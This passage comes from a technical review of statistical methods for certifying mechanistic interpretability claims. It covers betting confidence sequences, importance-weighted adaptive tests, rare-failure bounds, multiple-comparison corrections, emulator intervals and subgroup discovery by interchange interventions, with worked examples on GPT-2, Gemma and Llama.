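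Suppose the gambler bets 0.5 against a fidelity of 0.90. Each test in which the network agrees with the explanation multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, and each disagreement multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. The money reaches 20 after 62 straight agreements, and one disagreement cancels about 12 agreements. A bet of 1.11 would reach 20 after 29 straight agreements, but a single disagreement would lose almost all the money. Asiaee's method starts with a bet of zero, adjusts it after each result and never goes above 0.5. The sequence narrows quickly when the scores vary little, as they usually do for a good explanation.

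### What certification cost

To certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, the researcher keeps testing until the lower end of the sequence reaches 0.90. Asiaee counted how many tests this took for the pruned MNIST networks at a swap rate of 0.1, and for circuits of attention heads that recover GPT-2 small's behaviour on indirect object identification.

| Explanation | Estimated score | Certified at | Hoeffding sequence | Betting sequence |
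|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned network | 1.000 | 0.90 | 889 | 64 |
| Variance-based pruning, 256 units | 0.990 | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Variance-based pruning, 256 units | 0.990 | 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
| Merging, 256 units | 0.984 | 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Variance-based pruning, 128 units | 0.917 | 0.90 | Over 10,000 | 4,725 |
| GPT-2 circuit, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
| GPT-2 circuit, 13 heads | 0.972 | 0.95 | Over 2,000 | 357 |
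| GPT-2 circuit, 3 heads | 0.964 | 0.95 | Over 2,000 | 840 |

Betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in most of these cases. It takes 64 tests when none of them fails, so even the unpruned network, which matches itself perfectly, needed 64. Both the betting method and the one that needed 1,141 tests allow constant checking. A researcher who had instead planned a single Hoeffding interval would have needed 228 tests if the estimate came out at 0.99, and an exact one-sided binomial bound would have needed only 29 if none failed. Betting is most useful when the researcher doesn't know beforehand how many tests the claim will take.

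The number of tests needed depends mainly on the gap between the true score and the threshold. For Hoeffding intervals, halving the gap roughly quadruples that number, and if an explanation's fidelity is exactly at the threshold of 0.90, the study would probably never finish. The researcher should therefore set a maximum number of tests, and also stop if the upper end of the confidence sequence falls below the threshold, which refutes the claim. If the study reaches the maximum first, it neither certifies nor refutes the claim.

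Comparing two explanations takes fewer samples if you test both on the same inputs and interventions, because much of the variation cancels. At a swap rate of 0.5, Asiaee estimated a difference of 0.033 between merging units and removing them at random. The Hoeffding interval had a half-width of 0.067 and so included zero, but the betting interval had a half-width of 0.016, which was narrow enough to determine the sign of the difference.

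Asiaee also simulated a researcher who checked the interval every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value, and measured how often the sequences contained the true value. The lowest coverage reported is 0.930, which the appendix shows is for a 90% sequence. The lowest coverage over 500 runs was 0.966 for 95% sequences and 0.992 for 99% sequences, so the betting method's coverage was above the stated level in each case.

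### Weighting tests that were chosen adaptively

Concentrating tests where failures are likely biases a plain average. CIF corrects this by drawing each intervention from a mixture of the target distribution Π and any adaptive distribution q̃, then weighting the score:

$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Pi(i_t)}{q_t(i_t)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The weight can't exceed 1/(1 − α) because q_t is never smaller than (1 − α)Π. The estimand stays the same because the q_t cancels when one takes the expected value:

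$$\sum_i q_t(i)\,\frac{\Pi(i)}{q_t(i)}\,Y(x,i) = \sum_i \Pi(i)\,Y(x,i)$$

In the made-up network that fails when u exceeds 0.8 and c exceeds 0.75, suppose α is 0.5 and the adaptive half of the tests uses only values of u above 0.8. Then 60% of all tests have u above 0.8, and a quarter of those fail, so the unweighted failure rate is 15%. Each failing test has a weight of 1/3, so the weighted rate is 5%, the correct value.

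This method builds on *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), which evaluates one decision rule with data collected under another. A larger bound on the weights means the researcher needs more tests. With α = 0.3, the Hoeffding half-width is 1.43 times larger, which takes about twice as many tests to offset. Betting also needs more tests, because the method divides the weighted scores by the largest possible weight. Each agreement then earns 3.5% instead of 5%, and the minimum for certifying 0.90 rises from 64 tests to about 90.

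In Asiaee's experiment, certifying variance-based pruning took 131 tests with adaptive sampling and 64 with random sampling. In a closer case, with a fidelity of about 0.92, the median was 3,800 tests for a sampler that favoured units involved in earlier failures and 1,217 for random sampling. When the task was to show that a fidelity was below 0.70, the medians were 118 for the failure-guided sampler and 88 for random sampling, although the failure-guided sampler was faster in three of five matched runs. Asiaee suggests that adaptive sampling is better at exposing a bad explanation, but five runs are too few to support either method.

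Studies of other evaluation problems also favour simple sampling. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) estimated a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat adaptive rules. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) found that intervals tended to be narrowest when the chance of checking a case barely depended on how uncertain the prediction was. These results are another reason to measure failure rates on a separate set of random tests.

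### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate is a claim about an average, so it can hold even when the failures are concentrated in one part of the region. An explanation that fails everywhere in 1% of the region, and nowhere else, has a fidelity of 0.99. In Asiaee's experiment, that fidelity took 252 tests to certify at 0.95, and only about two or three of 252 random tests would land in that 1%. If that 1% consists of all the prompts in one language, the explanation can be certified even though it fails on every prompt in that language.

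Failures in real circuits cluster. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured the KL divergence between the full network's output and the circuit's. It averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64 on the worst pair of inputs, more than five standard deviations above the mean. The worst cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace. Asiaee certified circuits for the same task using a different score, so the results don't conflict. Still, a certified average would not have revealed the failures on romantic prompts. The greater-than circuit was more robust, and its most likely answer matched the network's even in the ten worst cases.

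When people will rely on individual predictions, a limit on a high percentile of the error is more informative than an average. With 95% confidence, the largest error in 59 random tests is at least as large as the 95th percentile of all errors. For the 99th percentile, the sixth-largest error in 1,049 random tests gives the same confidence and is usually a tighter limit than the maximum. Neither limit bounds the errors above its percentile.

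CIF's adaptive sampler also chooses only interventions, while the inputs remain independent random draws. In the made-up network, testing only values of u above 0.8 raises the failure rate from 5% to 25%, but no further, because three quarters of the prompts have c below 0.75. Choosing prompts as well could raise it to 100%. The same weighting works for prompts if the researcher knows each prompt's chance of selection. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) applies it to groups of test cases, such as prompt families or languages.

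Because clipping hides reversals, a certificate can mislead even about the average. Suppose a patch fully restores the behaviour on 97% of inputs but pushes it three times as far the wrong way on the other 3%. The true average effect is 0.97 − 0.09 = 0.88, but the average of the scores clipped to between 0 and 1 is 0.97, which is enough for a certificate at 0.95. Asiaee defends clipping because extreme scores can come from off-distribution interventions. Some may, but the researcher can't check after discarding them. Clipping at −1 instead of 0 gives an average of 0.94, which would fail the standard, but a Hoeffding interval of ±0.05 would then require 2,952 tests. A precaution that needs fewer tests is to count the patches that have a negative effect and bound their rate separately.

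### Rare failures

After n independent tests without a failure, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is

$$\pi_u = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

When no test fails, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which a clean record would have probability δ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. At 95% confidence, a 5% limit requires 59 clean tests and a 1% limit requires 299, as in the made-up network. A 0.1% limit requires 2,995. After 299 clean tests, a one-sided Hoeffding bound would be 7.1%, compared with the exact limit of 1%. If one of the 299 tests fails, the exact limit rises to 1.6%.

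These limits apply to the average failure rate across all prompts, so a rare kind of prompt can still fail often. If a group makes up 1% of prompts, 1,000 random tests include about ten from it, and ten tests without a failure limit that group's failure rate only to 26%. Testing each group separately solves this. With ten groups and an overall confidence of 95%, each group's limit has to hold with 99.5% confidence. Limiting the failure rate to 5% in every group then takes 104 tests per group without a failure, or 1,040 in all, compared with 59 for the average alone.

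Hait calculates how much wider the interval for the overall average becomes when a researcher builds it by combining such separate guarantees. With ten equally common groups and Hoeffding-type intervals, it is about four times as wide as an interval from the same number of pooled tests. Researchers who need only the average should therefore pool their tests, but they need the separate intervals if they report on each template or language.

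Groups can also make an average more precise. The best allocation, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group tests in proportion to

$$q_j\,\sigma_j$$

where q_j is the group's share of the population and σ_j is the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose 90% of prompts have a failure rate of 1% and the other 10% have a rate of 30%. The rarer group should get 34% of the tests. The weighted average then has about half the variance of one from simple random sampling, so half as many tests are enough. The researcher has to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot first.

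Direct testing isn't practical for failures that occur once in a million runs, since showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that takes about three million tests without a failure. One alternative is to split the event into stages. If a run has a 1% chance of reaching each of three stages from the one before, the overall chance is one in a million, but a few thousand runs can estimate each stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies conditional probabilities in this way. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead repeatedly shifts sampling toward partly written answers that look more likely to end in the failure. Both methods estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. To use them for interventions, a researcher would need a score for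 how close a test came to failing.

### Scanning many components

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them affected a task, about seven would still look important when each is tested with a separate 95% interval. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the error probability δ by the number of components K, and the number of tests needed per component grows slowly with K. A Hoeffding interval of ±0.05 takes 738 tests for one component, 1,732 for each of 144 heads and 2,816 for each of the network's 32,491 edges. The total can still be very large because every component may need its own runs.

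Revising an explanation until it passes creates the same problem. An explanation with a 5% failure rate has a 4.8% chance of passing all 59 tests. If a researcher tries ten different explanations with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 39%.

Comparisons with random controls need many controls for the same reason. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared selected attention heads with 20 random sets, and the smallest p-value that 20 controls can give is 1/21, or 0.048. The study had 12 settings. Under the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni, the smallest p-value must therefore be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, so no result could have passed, however strong the effect. The study would have needed at least 239 random sets.

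For a first screening, researchers are often better off limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected components that have no real effect. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) does this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and also reports exact binomial intervals. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the same rate with knockoffs, which are decoy features used to estimate how many of a method's selections are false. If the study will make a claim about only one component, the researcher can choose it on one set of prompts and compute the final interval on fresh ones, in which case the interval needs no correction for the search.

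### Comparison with emulator intervals

An emulator's interval for an average can be much narrower than a Hoeffding interval, because the emulator assumes that nearby tests have similar results. Suppose a researcher varies the strength of one intervention from 0 to 1 on a single prompt, and the output also lies between 0 and 1. The emulator has a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, a length-scale of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5.

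| Number of tests | Hoeffding, random strengths | Emulator, evenly spaced strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | ±0.41 | ±0.057 |
| 101 | ±0.14 | ±0.006 |

The emulator's half-width shrinks in proportion to 1/n here, while Hoeffding's shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The emulator loses most of this advantage when the claim covers a population of prompts that differ in unpredictable ways, because the tested prompts then have to be treated as a random sample, as they are for Hoeffding's bound. The advantage also shrinks as the number of variables grows.

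According to *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026), the emulator's uncertainty comes from the prior and is a different kind of quantity from the sampling error of random tests. Suppose the model refuses only between strengths 0.41 and 0.49. Eleven evenly spaced tests all miss this window, so the emulator's average is 0 ± 0.057, a range that excludes the true average of 0.08. If eleven random tests also find no refusals, the exact upper limit is 0.24, which gives a much wider range that includes the true average.

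Intervals can also be wrong when the kernel settings are estimated from the data. In *Probabilistic Integration* (2015), emulator intervals for an average were too narrow with few tests and approximately right with more. Rigorous intervals for Gaussian processes exist, but *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) describes earlier ones as too wide to be useful. Its own intervals are much narrower but still depend on assumptions about the response.

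The two approaches can work together. The researcher fits an emulator, averages its predictions μ over N cases drawn from the population, and then corrects that average with n new random tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu(w_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(y_t - \mu(w_t)\big)$$

If the emulator predicts a failure rate of 2%, but failures in the random tests exceed its predictions by 3 percentage points on average, the corrected estimate is 5%. Hsu and Shekhar use a weighted version of this estimator in a betting sequence and base the predictions on how older models answered the same questions. Their intervals remain valid even if the predictions are wrong.

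Nobody appears to have combined the two for interventions on activations, but the calculation is the same as long as each prediction is fixed before its test. If the emulator explains 80% of the variance in the scores and N is large, an ordinary large-sample interval needs only a fifth as many random tests to reach the same width. A poor emulator makes the interval wider but doesn't invalidate it.

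## Finding and reporting the inputs for which the claim holds

An average score doesn't show which inputs an explanation fails on, even if the score's confidence interval is narrow. An explanation that correctly predicts the results of 78% of interchange interventions may fail occasionally on every kind of input, or it may hold almost perfectly on most inputs and fail on an identifiable kind. In the second case, the researcher can replace a vague claim about all inputs with a precise one about those on which the explanation holds.

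Early work on causal abstraction looked for the largest set of inputs on which an explanation held without exception. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, object that a single failed swap then counts as total failure. Their method assigns each input to one of several explanations, or to none, and lets the researcher set the accuracy that each explanation must reach on its own inputs. They tested it on GPT-2 small trained on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. In one comparison, no single explanation was perfectly accurate on more than half of the inputs, but a combination was perfectly accurate on 75%. When they required only 80% accuracy, every explanation covered all the inputs, so they could not use this threshold to tell good explanations from poor ones.

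### Linking inputs by successful swaps

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this idea into a four-step method:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that later failures come from the explanation.
2. Find a location for the explanation's variable, using distributed alignment search (DAS) or by patching whole activations.
3. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions, and link the two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
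4. Train a classifier to recognise members of the group among new inputs.

The search starts separately from each of the ten inputs with the most links. It adds one input at a time, always the one that keeps the share of linked pairs highest, and stops when any addition would push that share below 98%. Because the 98% threshold applies to the group as a whole, a group can include an input with few or no links to the others. A group of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs and may have 99 missing links, so one input could lack links to all 99 others and still belong. Checking each member's own share of links before describing the group would reveal such inputs.

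### A score of 0.78 taken apart

In the logic task that Li and colleagues used, GPT-2 small reads six tokens and works out

$$\text{answer} = (A \wedge B) \vee C$$

A is true if the third and fifth tokens differ, B if the first and sixth differ, and C if the second and fourth match. The trained network was right 99.7% of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately began with a crude explanation, that some location holds the final answer. Using DAS, they found a location at the end of the prompt with near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and an earlier one with an IIA of about 0.78.

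At the earlier location, A ∧ B was false for almost every input in the main group. When A ∧ B is false, the answer equals C, so a feature that tracks only C can be mistaken for one that tracks the answer. For most of the remaining inputs, A ∧ B was true, so the answer was true regardless of C.

A short calculation shows that this accounts for most of the score. Suppose the location stores exactly C, and A, B and C are independent and each true half the time. After a swap, the network combines A ∧ B from the base input with C from the source input, but the explanation predicts the full answer for the source input.

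| A ∧ B in the two inputs | Share of swaps | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| False in both | 56% | 100% |
| True in both | 6% | 100% |
| True in only one | 38% | 50% |

The overall IIA would be 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. The score therefore averages over swaps that always succeed and swaps that succeed half the time. A better claim is that this location holds C.

Li and colleagues then made A ∧ B a separate variable and repeated the procedure. They found a near-perfect location for it and an earlier, weaker one where A was false throughout the main group. They conclude that the network computes (A ∧ B) ∨ C and not the equivalent formula (A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C).

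A tightly linked group can still be weak evidence. If A is false for every input in a group, A ∧ B is too, and the explanation predicts that no swap of that variable will change the answer, so an intervention that did nothing would get a perfect score. The group used to identify C is more convincing because it contains both true and false answers. For each group, researchers should separately report the score on swaps that the explanation predicts will change the output.

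### Lists of names and the languages of cities

The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The proposed explanation was that the model uses the position of the relevant sentence to find the answer. Li and colleagues patched the whole activation at layer 15, using 512 prompts that the model answered correctly. Only 24% of pairs were linked. Most prompts in the main group asked about one of the first three sentences or the last one.

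Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found this pattern by examining each position separately. With lists of 20, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of the list. The model also retrieved names through the item paired with them, and through a pointer directly to the answer. An explanation with all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the model's next-token probabilities. Studying the inputs outside a group can therefore reveal what an explanation is missing.

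Li and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise the group in new prompts, one on the position asked about and the other on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

| Classifier | IIA within the group | Linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Position: first three sentences or the last | 90% | 81% |
| SAE features | 98% | 97% |

Both rules generalised well, but a claim about swaps within a group covers a smaller share of pairs than of prompts. If all ten positions are equally common, the position rule accepts 40% of prompts but only 16% of pairs, because both prompts must qualify. In a quarter of those pairs, the two prompts ask about the same position, so the explanation predicts no change, and only 12% of all pairs are real tests of the claim.

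In the third, harder test, Llama-3.1-8B completed prompts such as "People in Paris speak", and the researchers trained a subspace to hold a city's language without its country, continent or other attributes. On held-out swaps, IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were linked. The method found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. A classifier based on SAE features reproduced the grouping with 90% accuracy.

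Those 98% scores are poor evidence that the subspace encodes language, because when both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer is "English" with or without the swap. Li and colleagues also conclude that the subspace separates a few large clusters but fails on swaps between languages. Here the method showed that an explanation fails but did not find a region where it works. The classifier's 90% accuracy also needs to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the largest group, which equals that group's share of cities.

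### Why the chosen group needs fresh tests

If a researcher picks the inputs on which an explanation succeeded and then reports its success on those same inputs, the score is inflated. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". Suppose an explanation's true accuracy at predicting the results of swaps is 80% on each of ten templates, and a researcher runs 20 tests per template. There is a 51% chance that at least one template scores 95% or more. If the researcher then reports that the claim holds on that template, new tests on it will still average 80%.

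Searching among pairs gives luck even more opportunities. Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2018), in *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, give a formula for the largest tightly linked group that appears when links are random:

$$k \approx \frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln n - \ln\ln n + \ln\frac{e\alpha}{2}\right) + \frac12, \qquad \alpha = \gamma\ln\frac{\gamma}{p} + (1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{1-p}$$

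Here n is the number of inputs, p is the share of all pairs that are linked, and γ is the share required within the group. With 512 inputs, 24% of pairs linked and a 98% requirement, k is about 8. Chance links can't plausibly explain the name-retrieval group, because the position rule alone covers four of the ten positions and still had 81% of its pairs linked. But Li and colleagues set the minimum group size at two for some of their searches, and a group of two or even eight inputs is weak evidence.

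The safest remedy is to test the group on new data. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) simulated trials that used one sample of 1,000 people to identify a subgroup and a separate sample of 500 to measure the effect. The intervals from the separate sample contained the true effect at least 95% of the time. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) notes that splitting data needs no assumptions but leaves less data for discovery. When new data are unavailable, *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) repeats the selection on perturbed results to estimate how much it inflated the effect, then subtracts that amount. Researchers who study networks can usually run more prompts, so they rarely need such a correction.

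The new prompts must not have been used to find the alignment, the group or the classifier. The classifier must also be used to select the prompts that belong to the group before any swaps are run. Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, so each new prompt should appear in only one pair, and 200 prompts give 100 pairs. If two of those pairs fail, the failure rate is at most 6.2% with 95% confidence.

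### The cost of pairs and the need for a plain description

Swapping activations between every pair of 512 inputs, in both directions, takes 261,632 runs. At 50 runs per second, that is about an hour and a half, but 10,000 inputs would take 23 days. A faster approach is to search for a group among a few hundred inputs, train the classifier, and test it on random pairs from the larger population.

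The search also excludes inputs that the network gets wrong. This removed very few inputs in the logic task, but on a harder task it could remove many of those that matter most for safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method starts from an explanation someone has already proposed, and that they tested mostly explanations with a single variable.

A group may also have no description that a person can use. In the city task, the SAE features with the most weight were only loosely related to the languages. An opaque classifier can still work as a filter, because a researcher can run it on a prompt's activation before intervening. But for a published claim, a plain rule with 90% accuracy may be more useful than an opaque one with 98%, because readers can apply the plain rule to their own prompts.

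Policy analysts have a similar problem when they describe which simulated futures lead to a bad outcome. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes a common tool, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which repeatedly trims a small share of the data from the edges of a box. Analysts judge the box by its coverage (the share of all relevant cases it contains), its density (the share of its cases that are relevant) and how easy it is to interpret. *REDS* (2019) extracts such boxes from a fitted model's predictions, which suggests a way to summarise an opaque classifier.

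In the made-up network that fails when the inserted value u exceeds 0.8 and the prompt feature c exceeds 0.75, the box "u at most 0.8" contains 84% of the cases where the explanation holds and no failures. Adding the overlapping box "c at most 0.75" covers the rest without including any failures. A researcher would still need new tests to confirm both boxes.

### Reading a region off an emulator

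Linking inputs by swaps doesn't suit steering, which has no source input to pair with the base. With continuous variables, the researcher can instead use an emulator to predict the error and keep the points where the error is probably within the tolerance ε. *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space* (2025) explains how such a region depends on the minimum probability required to keep a point. A minimum of 50% gives a large region with many doubtful points, and raising it makes the region smaller and safer.

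When each point in a region has at least a 95% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass can be lower than 95%, as *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2016) shows with two different kernels. For 20 independent points, each with a 95% chance, it would be only 36%. Errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so the true figure is usually higher, but it can still be far below 95%.

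Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, address this with conservative estimates. Applied to an explanation's error, the idea is to find the largest region Q for which

$$P\big(|e(w)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } w \in Q\big) \ge 0.95$$

One way to check a candidate region is to draw 1,000 complete error surfaces from the emulator and require at least 950 of them to stay within the tolerance everywhere in the region. Azzimonti and colleagues also choose further tests to reduce the uncertainty about the region.

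An emulator needs far fewer tests than a search over all pairs, and it gives ranges that a reader can check, such as "strengths from −2 to 3". But it assumes that nearby points behave alike. Linking inputs by swaps doesn't assume this about the inputs tested, although the classifier must make a similar assumption to extend the result to new inputs. Both methods end by fixing the region and then running new random tests inside it. Researchers have tried the linking method on networks, but conservative regions are still a method from computer experiments.

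### What to report

Asiaee's checklist for reports on interventions includes the populations of inputs and interventions, the score, and a confidence sequence. Researchers who chose tests adaptively should also report the share α drawn from the adaptive rule and confirm that they used weights. Those who picked the best of many components without correcting for that selection should describe the intervals as optimistic.

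A reader also needs to know which inputs were tested and which of them the claim failed on. The invented steering study below covers these points.

| Item | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| Inputs | English prompts about dividing money, from three templates, without the 6% for which the model named no amount |
| Interventions | One direction at layer 20, with strengths from −2 to 3, all equally likely |
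| Score and standard | A test passes if the gift is within 5 dollars of the prediction, and at least 95% must pass |
| Design | 300 spread-out tests to look for failures, then 400 random tests, each on a new prompt |
| Off-distribution tests | 48 of the 400, of which 3 failed, compared with 7 of the other 352 |
| Largest gap | No strength is more than 0.05 from a tested one, but no prompt had between 120 and 200 words |
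| Adaptive steps | 150 extra tests near early failures, after which the researcher narrowed the range from −5 to 5 |
| Interval | 2.5% of the random tests failed, and the failure rate is at most 4.2% with 95% confidence |
| Known failures | 6 of the 8 prompts that mentioned a charity |

The claim meets its standard, but it would mislead someone who planned to use it on prompts about charities. Excluding those prompts would lower the failure rate to 4 in 392, or 1%. But the researcher would have chosen that region using the same results, so the 1% rate would also need new tests.

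Counting off-distribution tests requires a cut-off. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural ones exceeds 2. It treats a flagged patch as harmful if the effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output, and marks a run as unreliable if more than 30% of components have harmful patches. A fixed cut-off of 2 is a poor choice. For normally distributed activations with 100 coordinates, the typical distance is about 10, so the rule would flag almost every natural activation. A density limit set at a percentile of natural activations avoids this. Calling every flagged patch with a large effect harmful is also too strict, because a valid patch can have a large effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) scores such detectors on cases where the misleading interventions are known, which is a better basis for choosing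 one.

The range of values used in the intervention should be reported just as carefully. Grant and colleagues point out that some patching experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15, which a reader could not infer from the word "patched".

Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning a circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits and how much the error varies. They also ask researchers to disclose whether a circuit appears only under particular settings, and to vary the strength of the intervention. When they varied the noise added to GPT-2 small's inputs from 0.01 to 5, the overlap between circuits was least consistent around 0.2. A study that used only that noise level could not show whether its circuit was typical.

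A report is most useful if it comes with a file of every test, listing the input, the intervention value, the score and the reason for choosing it. Readers can then look for tests that resemble their own prompts and recalculate the failure rate for a different mix of inputs.
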